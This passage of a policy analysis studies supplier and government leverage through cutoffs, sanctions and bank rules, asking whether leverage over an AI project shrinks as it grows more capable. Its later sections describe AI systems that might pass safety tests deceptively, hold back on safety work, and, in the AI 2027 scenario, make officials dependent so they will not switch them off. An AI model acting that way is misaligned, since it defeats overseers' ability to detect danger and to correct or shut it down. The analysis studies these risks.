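Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some economists and politicians urged Europe to stop buying. Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, refused, warning that an immediate stop would cause a recession in Europe. Economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann had estimated that losing all Russian energy at once would reduce Germany's output by between 0.5 and 3 per cent. The EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil that year, but not gas.

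Russia cut off the gas. Its state gas company, Gazprom, stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria in April because they would not pay in roubles. It reduced deliveries to Germany through the Nord Stream pipeline in June and ended them around the start of September, blaming technical faults and Western sanctions. Explosions wrecked the pipeline later in September.

The European price of gas rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to almost €340 in August 2022, then fell below €30 by May 2023. Germans cut their gas use by about a fifth, and output in the industries that use the most energy fell by about the same proportion. But the German economy grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2023. The EU's output grew by about 3.5 per cent in 2022 and 0.5 per cent in 2023. European governments set aside roughly €650 billion to protect households and firms from high energy prices,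 according to the research institute Bruegel.

Europe had not acted because it expected to suffer losses itself, but these turned out to be smaller than many of its leaders had feared. The comparison is imperfect, because the winter was mild and Russia's gradual cuts gave Europe several months to fill its gas stores. An overnight stop in March would have hurt more. Even so, officials who ask industry what a cutoff would cost should expect high estimates, since the firms that would suffer have reason to emphasise the danger and may not yet have looked hard for substitutes.

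The cutoff also hurt Russia. Gazprom's exports beyond the former Soviet Union fell by about 45 per cent in 2022. It still made a record profit in the first half of that year, because the shortage raised the price of the gas it continued to sell, but in 2023 it lost about $7 billion, its first annual loss in more than two decades. Most of the pipelines that had served Europe could not carry the gas to other buyers. The cutoff also failed to coerce Europe, which kept arming Ukraine. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to end the remaining imports of Russian gas by autumn 2027, when Europe would have had more than five years to build terminals and find other suppliers.

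The United States has also accepted losses by restricting sales to Huawei, ZTE's larger Chinese rival. In May 2019 the Commerce Department required American firms to get a licence before selling to Huawei, saying that the company threatened national security and had violated sanctions on Iran. Huawei had bought about $11 billion of American parts and services the year before. The chip designer Broadcom soon cut its annual revenue forecast by $2 billion, citing the Huawei restrictions and the wider trade conflict.

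In 2020 the United States extended its export rules on Huawei to foreign factories using American technology. TSMC, which had earned about 14 per cent of its 2019 revenue from Huawei's chip business, stopped supplying Huawei that September. Other customers took up the capacity, and TSMC's revenue grew by about a quarter in dollar terms in 2021. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent that year, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands.

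The controls on Huawei were still in force six years after they began. They badly damaged its phone business, but Huawei also found substitutes. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and by 2024 its revenue was within 4 per cent of its 2020 peak.

### What separates the cases

The table treats Russia as the sender in the gas case and the Dutch government as the sender in the Nexperia case. The entries on substitutes and danger are judgements.

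| Case | Sender's substitutes | Danger the sender saw | Time to prepare | Who bore the sender's losses | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusal, 2018–19 | Few at first | Its owner's ties to the Kremlin | None | Aluminium users and plants, many in allied countries | 17 days to first relief, 296 to full |
| ZTE, 2018 | Some other buyers for parts | A broken settlement | None | American parts makers | 89 days |
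| Nexperia, 2025 | Few, since carmakers must test new parts | Loss of technology from Europe | None | Carmakers, many of them abroad | 50 days |
| SpaceX, 2025 | Almost none for many missions | None, in a political quarrel | None | NASA and the military, had it gone ahead | Threat not carried out |
| Russian gas, 2022 | Few other buyers for pipeline gas | European support for Ukraine | Russia chose the moment | Gazprom and the Russian state | No reversal |
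| Huawei, from 2019 | Many other buyers for scarce chips | Spying and military technology | Over a year of temporary licences | American chip firms and TSMC | No reversal by 2025 |

Whether a sender goes through with a cutoff depends a good deal on how easily it can replace the other side. Officials found few alternatives to SpaceX, while TSMC easily replaced Huawei as a customer. But Russia cut off Europe's pipeline gas even though it had few other customers for it, so a lack of substitutes does not always stop a sender.

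The most useful comparison is between ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese telecoms companies that faced the same American president. Washington held out much longer against Huawei, which it considered more dangerous, even though Huawei bought nearly five times as much from American suppliers. The sender's losses therefore did not decide the matter. ZTE also had an easier way out, because it could pay a fine for a specific offence, whereas Huawei could not easily prove that it would never help the Chinese state.

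Time to prepare also mattered in Huawei's case. The Commerce Department issued temporary licences until August 2020 so that rural American phone companies could keep running networks built with Huawei's equipment. The Treasury gave Rusal's customers similar relief, but only after the price of aluminium had jumped.

The side imposing a sanction or cutoff seems to retreat sooner when the losses fall on people who did not choose the dispute but can complain to that side. Ireland and Sweden could lobby Washington about Rusal's plants, and Germany and Japan had large car industries that needed Nexperia's chips. By contrast, the Russian state largely owned Gazprom, so the company had little chance of resisting a Kremlin decision.

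These are prominent cases, and the factors tend to occur together. The Huawei case combined many substitutes, a serious perceived danger and a long period of notice, so it cannot show on its own which mattered most. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic helps a little to separate them. The administration that kept SpaceX's contracts dropped Claude eight months after its review. Officials were angry with the head of each company, but only Anthropic had close competitors.

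### How often sanctions work

The most widely used data come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which examined sanctions that governments had used for foreign-policy goals since the First World War. According to Elliott's summary in *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, sanctions contributed to at least partial success in 70 of 204 observations, or 34 per cent. When the United States acted alone between 1970 and 2000, it succeeded in only 10 of 52.

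Sanctions succeeded much more often when the demand was smaller, as the earlier model of a threat predicts. When governments used sanctions without military force, they succeeded in 56 per cent of cases where their goals were modest and 29 per cent of cases where they sought regime change.

Other scholars think 34 per cent is too high. Robert Pape re-examined an earlier version of the data and put the success rate at 5 per cent, because he thought military force or other causes explained many of the supposed successes. The list also includes sanctions that officials never expected to work. Satisfying an angry public is sometimes the main reason for imposing sanctions, but Hufbauer and his co-authors do not count that as a success, as an essay for Cato Unbound explains.

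Friendly countries yield to sanctions more often than hostile ones. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) explains that a country expecting many future disputes with the country sanctioning it worries that giving in now will weaken it in those disputes, so it holds out even when the sanctions hurt. Allies expect fewer disputes and have less to fear from conceding. But the expectation of future disputes also makes countries most eager to sanction their adversaries, so they tend to use sanctions where they are least likely to get much.

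Two cases from the early 1990s fit this pattern. UN sanctions cut Iraq's output to about half its pre-war level, but Iraq still refused to leave Kuwait. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, and a new Israeli government agreed in 1992 to freeze new settlement construction.

An AI project could have reason to settle a dispute quickly or to hold out. A cloud firm and a developer that expect to work together for years may settle quickly. Anthropic had more reason to hold out against the Pentagon, because a company that drops two limits under threat can expect the government to threaten it again over another.

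### Why lists of imposed sanctions understate leverage

A threat that works never has to be carried out, so it leaves no sanction for researchers to count. Suppose a government threatens 100 targets and 60 give in. It backs down against 15 of the others and imposes sanctions on the remaining 25, of which 8 eventually yield. A list of imposed sanctions would show 8 successes in 25, or 32 per cent, although 68 of the 100 targets gave in.

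Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, tested whether this happens in practice by looking at 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment. American law requires officials to announce threats in many such disputes, which makes the threats easier to find. The United States imposed no sanctions in 69 per cent of the disputes. It won significant concessions in 66.7 per cent of those, compared with 41.7 per cent of the disputes in which it imposed sanctions.

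The gap between the success rates of threats and imposed sanctions varied with the type of dispute. In environmental disputes, threats alone succeeded 92 per cent of the time and imposed sanctions 53 per cent. In trade disputes the figures were 56 and 33 per cent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance even by a lenient standard. Governments may also give in more easily over fishing nets than over national security, though Drezner argues that higher stakes would make both threats and imposed sanctions less successful.

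The gap between the success rates of threats and imposed sanctions is smaller in a larger dataset. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 ended with only a threat. If negotiated settlements count as successes, threats alone succeeded in 262 cases (about 46 per cent) and sanctions in 314 (about 37 per cent). These rates count cases with unknown outcomes as failures, and in a negotiated settlement the sender may also have given something up.

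Both datasets therefore show that leaving out threats makes economic pressure look weaker than it is. They give less support to the bargaining models' assumption that targets calculate neatly. More than half the successes in the larger dataset came after the sender had imposed sanctions, when a well-informed target should already have given in. Some targets probably thought the sender was bluffing. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, found that threats worked much better when the threatened sanctions would cost the target more, and that their advantage over imposed sanctions grew when the two sides were less uncertain about each other.

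Selection also works in the other direction, because senders sometimes never make a threat when they expect to lose too much themselves. If the government in the example had stayed silent in another 100 disputes because a cutoff would have hurt it too much, its threats would have changed conduct in only 68 of 200 disputes, or 34 per cent. Researchers rarely see these cases, which may include some cloud firms' disputes with AI developers. Trump's quarrel with Musk was unusually public, and outsiders learned about the SpaceX scorecards only because someone told reporters.

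### Where the comparison with an AI project fails

The success rates in the two large datasets are weak evidence of how often a threat against an AI developer would work, because the datasets cover governments putting pressure on other governments. An AI project that faces its own government can sue, lobby and appeal to voters, as Anthropic and its customers did in 2026. As a foreign company, ZTE had fewer of these options and depended on Beijing to negotiate for it.

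In the historical cases, the side imposing the restrictions also tended to face one main kind of loss. The United States risked losing goods and services it needed in the Rusal and SpaceX cases, and lost sales in the ZTE and Huawei cases. A host government that cut off a leading AI project would face both kinds of loss, because its agencies and companies would lose the project's models and its chip and cloud firms would lose a very large customer. Its losses could therefore be greater, relative to the size of the target, than in any of these cases.

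Above all, these targets were not becoming more capable every month. Rusal's smelters made the same metal in January 2019 as in April 2018, so the Treasury could keep extending its licences without making Rusal more dangerous. If an AI project received ten months of licences so that the sender's own hospitals and banks could find substitutes, it could use that time to train its next model.

Huawei's case is a mild version of this problem. The company stockpiled chips in the months before the 2020 rules took effect, which kept some of its products going long after TSMC stopped supplying it. That stockpile shrank as Huawei used it, whereas a more capable AI model may help its developer build the next one.

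If a six-month notice period saved a government $15 billion in disruption, but the expected harm from the project's work grew by $5 billion a month, the notice would add $30 billion in expected harm, twice what it saved. The Pentagon did not face this tradeoff when it phased out Claude, because it wanted to replace a vendor, not slow Anthropic's research. A government that feared the research would have to choose between a sudden cutoff, with heavy losses on its own side, and a gradual one that gave the project time to do what the government feared.

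## Whether leverage shrinks as an AI project becomes more capable

An AI project that keeps improving becomes worth more to its suppliers, customers and government, so they would lose more from a cutoff. But they would lose only what they cannot replace, so their threats weaken mainly when the project pulls ahead of the alternatives. Their threats also weaken when the project poses dangers they cannot see, even if good alternatives exist.

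### Who makes the claim

The texts that come closest to making this claim are about people losing control of AI, and none of them discusses chip or cloud suppliers.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) considers AI systems that plan, understand their situation and may seek power that nobody meant to give them. He expects developers to release some of them anyway, because they will prove so useful in testing that it becomes "increasingly difficult to resist deploying them". He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or win elections for whoever rewards them. In a pandemic, people would face very strong pressure to use the chimpanzees. He adds that if such a system later misbehaved, people might be "unwilling to pay the costs required" to correct it.

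In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry less about any single system. They argue that states serve their citizens largely because they need citizens' work and taxes. If AI did most of the work, governments would become "more reliant on AI systems and the profits they generate", much as some governments rely on oil revenue and can neglect their people. The paper comes closest to discussing cutoffs when it says of rules that limit AI's influence that "the more value they sacrifice, the greater the incentive to circumvent them".

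*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the comparison with oil states and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax might pay for looking after them, but it would also give the treasury another reason to keep the models running.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, follows an American company called OpenBrain. By the end of 2027, senior officials spend hours a day with its latest system, Agent-5, and losing it would feel "as disabling as having to work without a laptop". They could still "pull the plug", but they hardly want to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also distinguishes being able to stop a system from being willing to.

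These are arguments and a story, so they can show how leverage might shrink but not that it is shrinking. They also tend to assume that AI keeps advancing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If AI severely damaged the economy that pays for it, a project could lose customers and investors long before it became indispensable.

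### What happens when the value triples

In the earlier model, a threat is credible if the sender's cost, v(1 − s)T, is less than the harm it expects to prevent, qB. The example began with a cost of $20 billion.

Suppose the project improves until its yearly value to the sender (v) triples to $300 billion, while the cutoff still lasts half a year (T) and still has an even chance of working (q = 0.5).

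| Situation | Share replaced (s) | Cost to the sender | Harm averted must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 0.6 | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Rivals stay close | 0.8 | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| The project pulls ahead | 0.3 | $105 billion | $210 billion |
| The sender cuts off the whole industry | 0 | $150 billion | $300 billion |

The project is equally valuable in the last three rows, yet the cost varies fivefold. At the start, the project was worth $100 billion a year and the substitutes could provide $60 billion of that, so a sender lost value at a rate of $40 billion a year. If rivals improve too and can provide $240 billion of the project's $300 billion, the rate rises only to $60 billion. If they can provide just $90 billion, the rate rises to $210 billion.

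The loss from a cutoff therefore depends more on the project's lead over its substitutes than on its capability. If substitutes could replace about 87 per cent of the tripled value, the loss would be no larger than it was at the start.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a dependence on AI in general, so it matters mostly for a threat to the whole industry. A government that lived off AI profits could still do without one of five similar developers.

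A threat can also lose some of its force and remain credible. Suppose that B doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion while v triples and s stays at 0.6. The expected benefit of a cutoff was 2.5 times its cost and is now about 1.7 times, so the threat is still credible. If the project had pulled ahead, the expected benefit of $100 billion would fall just short of the $105 billion cost. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that people's means of controlling AI can remain adequate even when AI's capabilities grow faster than those means, provided there was some margin to begin with.

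### Whether the alternatives keep up

An AI project's lead may widen by itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments finance more data centres.

So far the loop has not given any developer a lead that rivals can't close. The top model has changed often, and the best open-weight models trail by about four months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that scaling up may bring diminishing returns, with developers needing ever-larger investments to keep improving at the same rate. That would help followers catch up.

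But a gap of a few months could come to matter much more. In AI 2027, automated researchers make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. At that speed, a two-month gap equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace. Carlsmith makes the general point that when capabilities grow faster, a shorter lead in time can be a larger advantage. The share that substitutes replace could therefore fall sharply even if every rival stayed the same number of months behind, which makes the four-month figure less reassuring if AI research is speeding up.

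Doing the work without AI is also a substitute, but it may become a worse one over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over, even before it does. A government that waited ten years to cut off an AI system might find few people who could still do the system's work.

### Which rivals count

A rival helps a sender only if the sender could use the rival's products. In AI 2027, a Chinese developer called DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain when researchers find signs that OpenBrain's AI is working against them. A joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, partly because a pause could hand the lead to China. The Pentagon could not replace OpenBrain's models with DeepCent's, so having DeepCent close behind means the United States has more to lose by stopping. With five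 close American rivals, it would have had less to lose, because the Pentagon could have used their models instead.

Close rivals can also make a cutoff pointless. If the danger comes from an ability that every developer is about to have, stopping one of them averts little harm. In the case where rivals stay close, the cutoff costs $30 billion. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the harm at stake would have to exceed $300 billion to justify that cost, the same threshold as for cutting off the whole industry in the table.

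Competition therefore preserves leverage over a project's own misconduct, such as lying to inspectors or neglecting security, because competitors can do its work without repeating the offence. It helps much less when a government wants to stop anyone from developing a dangerous ability. A project far ahead of the rest is then a better target. If q were 0.9 because nobody else was close, the $105 billion cutoff would be worth imposing once the harm exceeded about $117 billion, instead of $210 billion.

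### When the danger is plain to see

A more capable project may also frighten people more, which raises B. In the example, a sender who was barely willing to act at the start would need B to grow by half if rivals stayed close, and more than fivefold if the project pulled ahead.

Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently frightening failures could set off "extreme and globally-coordinated responses", such as large-scale bans on some automated systems. He points out that nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, and that people have avoided human cloning on ethical grounds.

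Neither example required anyone to give up much that they could not replace. Utilities could burn coal or gas instead of uranium, and hardly anyone's income depended on cloning people. Carlsmith's discouraging example is climate change. Scientists calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were forming a consensus by the 1980s, but the problem has kept getting worse. For most of that time, fossil fuels were very valuable and hard to replace. Climate damage is also slow and widely spread, which may explain the delay just as well. Still, these cases give little reason to think that fear alone would make governments cut off a project they could not replace.

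The same ability can also make a model both dangerous and useful. A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and the people who defend hospitals and banks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which examines the June controls on Anthropic's models, notes that when a government withholds the best AI from defenders, attackers still have access to AI that is nearly as good. A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks could therefore raise both B and v, leaving a government more afraid of a leading project and more in need of it.

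A fault found only in one project's models, such as deceiving users, would raise B without making the models more useful, and some customers would leave. Leverage should shrink least when the danger is of this kind, provided outsiders learn of it.

### A more capable project may need more chips

Making AI more capable has so far required rapidly growing amounts of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing used for training is growing fivefold a year. It estimates that the largest training runs cost about $500 million in computing and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. In the scenario *AI 2027*, even OpenBrain's 300,000 automated researchers are short of chips for their experiments.

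A project's losses from a cutoff, L in the earlier model, should therefore grow with its ambitions. If a project could use only its existing chips while rivals that started with the same training capacity expanded theirs fivefold in a year, it would end the year with a fifth of each rival's capacity.

A larger L can make up for a less believable threat, because the project compares K, the cost of complying, with its expected loss, which is L times the chance of a cutoff. If L triples from $30 billion to $90 billion while K stays at $10 billion, the project will yield when it puts that chance above one in nine, rather than one in three. But K may well grow too, because delaying a model by a month costs more when the model is worth more. If K also tripled, the threshold would still be one in three.

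As the project's orders grow, its suppliers would also lose more sales by cutting it off. A government does not earn those sales, so the project's need for chips adds more to a government's leverage than to a supplier's.

A large lead also makes a cutoff more damaging to the sender and easier for the project to endure. A developer two years ahead of everyone could lose six months and still be in front, whereas one with a two-month lead would lose first place.

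The need for outside chips may not last, either. The Safety Report expects gains to depend more on better algorithms if spending on computing slows. At the extreme, a project could supply itself. In AI 2027's scenario, factories run by Agent-5 are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and AI 2027 guesses that such an economy could double in about a year without outside trade. A project that made its own chips and electricity would not be hurt by an input cutoff, however willing others were to impose one. Outside leverage could therefore grow for some years, as training runs get bigger, and then disappear. The timing in AI 2027 is guesswork, and chip factories are probably among the hardest things for a project to build itself.

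### A state that fears the project

A government might act against a very powerful project out of concern for its own authority. In AI 2027, the White House comes to worry that OpenBrain is "becoming too powerful". It puts officials on a committee that helps run the company, rather than cutting off its chips. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest.

The story's White House also plans to seize the data centres of trailing American companies for OpenBrain if the country's lead is in danger, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing from 20 to 50 per cent. A commenter in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, notes that the president takes a similar step in the scenario's more hopeful ending. He shuts down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing to OpenBrain.

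By doing so, the government would destroy its own substitutes. It would move from the table's second row towards the last, and the cost of stopping OpenBrain for six months could rise from $30 billion to nearly $150 billion. In exchange it would get a say inside the project, and would have less need of threats because it could give orders. But the officials giving those orders would then draw their own power from the project. AI 2027's own summary says that the people deciding whether to slow down "stand to lose a lot of power" if they do.

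A state that fears an AI project it also needs seems at least as likely to take it over as to cut off its chips. Hegseth showed some of this inclination in February 2026, when one of his two threats to Anthropic was to compel the company to provide Claude.

A hostile foreign state has less reason to hesitate before cutting off a project's supplies, because it may get almost nothing from the project and fear it greatly. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests that China might consider attacking American data centres if it were about to lose the AI race. In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. Such a state has no contract to cancel, so it would have to use force, and the risk of war could easily outweigh the advantage of not depending on the project.

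Most governments outside the United States and China have very little leverage over a leading AI project. According to figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*, those two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing that runs frontier AI and produced all 50 of the top-ranked models. Countries that only buy access to these models may depend on them more each year, and few of them control anything a leading project needs.

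### Danger that nobody can see

The argument so far depends on senders judging the danger fairly accurately. But they act on the harm they expect, and a system that appears safe and useful becomes more valuable without increasing that expected harm.

Carlsmith argues that a capable AI system with aims of its own, unlike an ordinary machine, might try to pass its safety tests, because good behaviour would get it released and give it more influence. He also expects fewer early warnings as systems improve, since a more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will notice. Training may make this worse, because penalising a system for lying might teach it only "don't tell lies that would get detected".

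This makes a good test result easy to misread. Suppose a government thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and doing $1 trillion of harm, so B is $100 billion. If q is 0.5, a cutoff has an expected benefit of $50 billion. If rivals are close and the cutoff costs $30 billion, the threat is credible.

The model then passes a safety test that every safe model passes. If a dangerous model would pass only 20 per cent of the time, the chance that this one is dangerous falls to about 2 per cent, and the benefit of a cutoff falls to $11 billion. But if a dangerous model is capable enough to pass 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent, and the benefit is still $45 billion. A government that kept using the 20 per cent figure, which might have been right for older, weaker models, would give up a threat of a cutoff that it should keep.

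As Carlsmith says, people may also get better at detecting deception. In the AI 2027 scenario, researchers find that OpenBrain's AI does better at some safety work when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back, and tools that examine its internal workings raise alarms. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and the committee lets the AI continue.

Whether such evidence justifies a cutoff depends on what the cutoff would cost. With $1 trillion of harm at stake and q at 0.5, a cutoff that costs $30 billion is worth imposing once the chance of danger exceeds 6 per cent. If it costs $105 billion, the chance has to exceed 21 per cent. A project that has pulled ahead costs more to stop, so justifying a cutoff requires stronger evidence of danger, at a stage when the project's faults may be harder to find.

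### Making others dependent on purpose

A project that feared a cutoff could try to give others more to lose by cutting it off. In AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 does this itself. It could try to seize power openly, but people might still switch it off, so it makes itself useful to officials, arranges favours between them and discredits the few who object.

A project's owners could do something similar without a scheming AI's help. They might sell to government agencies below cost, encourage customers to scrap their older software, hire away rivals' best researchers or put data centres in the districts of influential politicians. These can also be ordinary business decisions, so outsiders would struggle to prove the motive without internal documents. OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a 5 per cent stake, which would make cutting the company off more expensive whatever its reasons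 for the offer.

A project can raise the sender's cost by weakening the alternatives as well as by improving its own product. In the original example, reducing s from 0.6 to 0.4 raises that cost from $20 billion to $30 billion. To get the same effect through better models, the project would have to become 50% more valuable. The sender might not notice the change, because it learns how good its substitutes are only when it has to use them.

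A government department could find out earlier what would stop working in a cutoff by running on a second developer's models for a week each year. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that tested fallbacks make it cheaper to interrupt a system. If a project is worth $300 billion a year to a country, raising s, the share of that value that backups can replace, from 0.6 to 0.8 would cut the cost of a six-month cutoff from $60 billion to $30 billion, so even expensive backups could be worthwhile. But the department would have to pay for them every year, and they would look like waste if the leading project was cheap and reliable.

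### What governments did in 2026

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that leverage does not simply fall as an AI project becomes more valuable. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion to around $50 billion between Trump's February order to drop Claude and the June controls on its newest models, but this growth did not make the government more cautious.

But both actions cost the government much less than an input cutoff would have. The Pentagon had other vendors and time to switch, and customers who lost Fable 5 for 18 days could use an older Claude model. Even if the June order had removed every Claude model for those 18 days and customers had found no substitute, they would have lost only about $2.5 billion worth of service at the prices they were paying. Over a full year, they would have lost $50 billion worth.

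The events of 2026 are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that growth alone protects a project. They are consistent with the version in which protection depends on a project's lead over its substitutes, but they barely test it, because the government never confronted a developer whose work nobody else could do.

Mythos is the closest example of leverage shrinking as a model becomes more capable. Officials were quickest to make exceptions for it, both after the Pentagon's ban and during the June controls, even though its hacking ability made it one of the most dangerous models. It was also the hardest to replace, which may explain the exceptions, but officials may have made them simply because its users were easier to vet.

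## How banking and cloud rules handle firms too important to fail

Bank regulators have long faced a problem like that of a government dealing with an AI project it cannot replace. A government can announce that it will let a big bank fail, but when the bank is about to collapse, a rescue often looks cheaper. Suppose the failure would cost the country €200 billion and a rescue €30 billion. Officials would save €170 billion by rescuing the bank despite their announcement, and the bank's owners and lenders can work this out in advance.

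In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. Markets panicked, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to rescue the insurer AIG.

### What the expectation of a rescue does

People tend to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a bank has €5 billion of its owners' money and €95 billion of borrowed money. It can make a bet with a 90 per cent chance of earning €3 billion and a 10 per cent chance of losing €40 billion. On average the bet loses €1.3 billion, but the owners can lose only their €5 billion, so on average they gain €2.2 billion.

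The lenders would have a one-in-ten chance of losing €35 billion, an average loss of €3.5 billion. If they expected to bear that loss, they would charge enough extra interest to make the bet unattractive to the owners. They charge nothing extra when they expect the state to cover it, so the bank takes the bet.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets out the international method for scoring banks' systemic importance in *Global systemically important banks*. The paper adds that the expectation of government support distorts competition and makes future distress more likely. The committee's rules are part of a package meant to make large banks less likely to fail and their failures less damaging. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis, published the package in 2011, according to its *2025 list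 of global systemically important banks* (2025).

### How supervisors score a bank

Supervisors take a bank's share of the total for a large sample of banks and multiply it by 10,000 to express it in basis points. They do this in five categories, each worth a fifth of the final score:

- size
- business across borders
- interconnectedness, meaning how much the bank owes other financial firms and they owe it
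- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be to replace services such as payments and looking after securities
- complexity

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list of global systemically important banks, although supervisors can overrule the result in exceptional cases.

An invented bank might score as follows.

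| Category | Share of the sample | Raw score | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| Cross-border business | 3% | 300 | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | 1.5% | 150 | 150 |
| Substitutability | 9% | 900 | 500 |
| Complexity | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| Average | | 350 | 270 |

The banks in the sample had total exposures of €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, so 2 per cent of that is about €2.25 trillion.

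A listed bank must fund more of its business with its owners' money. This surcharge starts at 1 per cent of the bank's risk-weighted assets and rises to 1.5 per cent at a score of 230 and 2 per cent at 330. The invented bank, with a score of 270, faces a surcharge of 1.5 per cent, so if its risk-weighted assets were €1 trillion, it would need an extra €15 billion from its owners.

That money absorbs losses and gives the owners more to lose. But in the earlier example, the owners would need €27 billion at stake, instead of €5 billion, before the bet was no longer worth making. A surcharge of a few percentage points therefore reduces moral hazard but doesn't eliminate it.

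The bank's substitutability score counts as 500 because the committee caps that category, having found that it influenced the scores of banks dominant in payments and custody more than intended. Without the cap, the invented bank would score 350 and face a surcharge of 2 per cent. With the cap, the bank could give up two-fifths of its hardest-to-replace business and its score would not change. This is a serious weakness in a measure of the damage a sudden stop would do, since much of that damage comes from losing services that nobody else can quickly provide.

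On 25 November 2026 the FSB published a list of 29 global systemically important banks, according to Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank facing a capital surcharge of 2.5 per cent. No bank is in the higher 3.5 per cent band, and regulators want to keep it empty because it discourages the biggest banks from growing further, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). Countries can be stricter, and the Federal Reserve's own method gave JPMorgan double the Basel surcharge, according to Migliorato (2025), in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring*.

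### MetLife and the firms that are not banks

AIG was an insurer, so Congress wanted a way to supervise large financial firms that are not banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, designate any such firm whose distress could threaten the country's financial stability. A designated firm came under the Federal Reserve's supervision and had to plan for its own failure. In 2013 the council designated AIG, the insurer Prudential Financial, and GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm. It designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

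MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down its designation. She found that the council had ignored its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into trouble. She also found that it had assumed MetLife's failure would cause others large losses instead of properly estimating those losses, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in January 2018.

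Collyer faulted the council for leaving out the likelihood of failure, which the Basel score omits on purpose, but did not rule out that insurers could be systemically important. Regulators who want to designate a new kind of firm therefore need a law that clearly specifies whether the damage its failure would cause is enough on its own.

GE Capital instead sold more than half its assets and relied less on short-term borrowing, and the council removed its designation in June 2016. Its shrinkage was partly the outcome regulators wanted, though its parent also had commercial reasons to leave lending. The council later removed the designations of AIG and Prudential too, which left no designated firms of this type by the end of 2018.

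Some critics of designation feared that it would increase moral hazard, because lenders could see from an official list which firms the state considers too important to lose. The stricter rules that come with designation have to outweigh this effect.

### Preparing for a bank to fail

A resolution plan describes how authorities could wind down or transfer a firm while its essential services continue. A bank's plan lists the services that others depend on and the staff, software and contracts each one needs. It also sets out how much cash the bank would need in the days after a failure and which businesses it could sell.

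Most large American banks have failure plans in which only the parent company goes bankrupt. Its shareholders and bondholders would take the losses, while the subsidiaries that hold deposits and make payments would stay open.

American regulators can punish a bank that lacks an adequate plan for being wound down if it fails. In December 2016 they found that Wells Fargo had not fixed problems in its plan and barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses. They lifted the restrictions four months later, after the bank improved the plan.

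The plan works only if someone other than the state can absorb the losses. Since 2019 the largest banks have had to hold a minimum amount of equity and debt that can absorb them. When a bank is close to failing, authorities can write down the debt or turn it into shares, which is called a bail-in.

Suppose a bank has €1,000 billion of assets, funded by €60 billion from its owners, €100 billion of bonds suitable for a bail-in, and €840 billion from depositors and other lenders. If the bank loses €80 billion, the owners lose their entire €60 billion and the bondholders lose €20 billion. The authorities convert the remaining €80 billion of bonds into shares, so the bondholders own a bank that can pay its depositors in full.

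In the earlier model of a threat, a bail-in makes refusing a rescue less damaging for a government. Bondholders who believe the government will refuse also have a reason to charge a risky bank higher interest.

### Did the reforms work?

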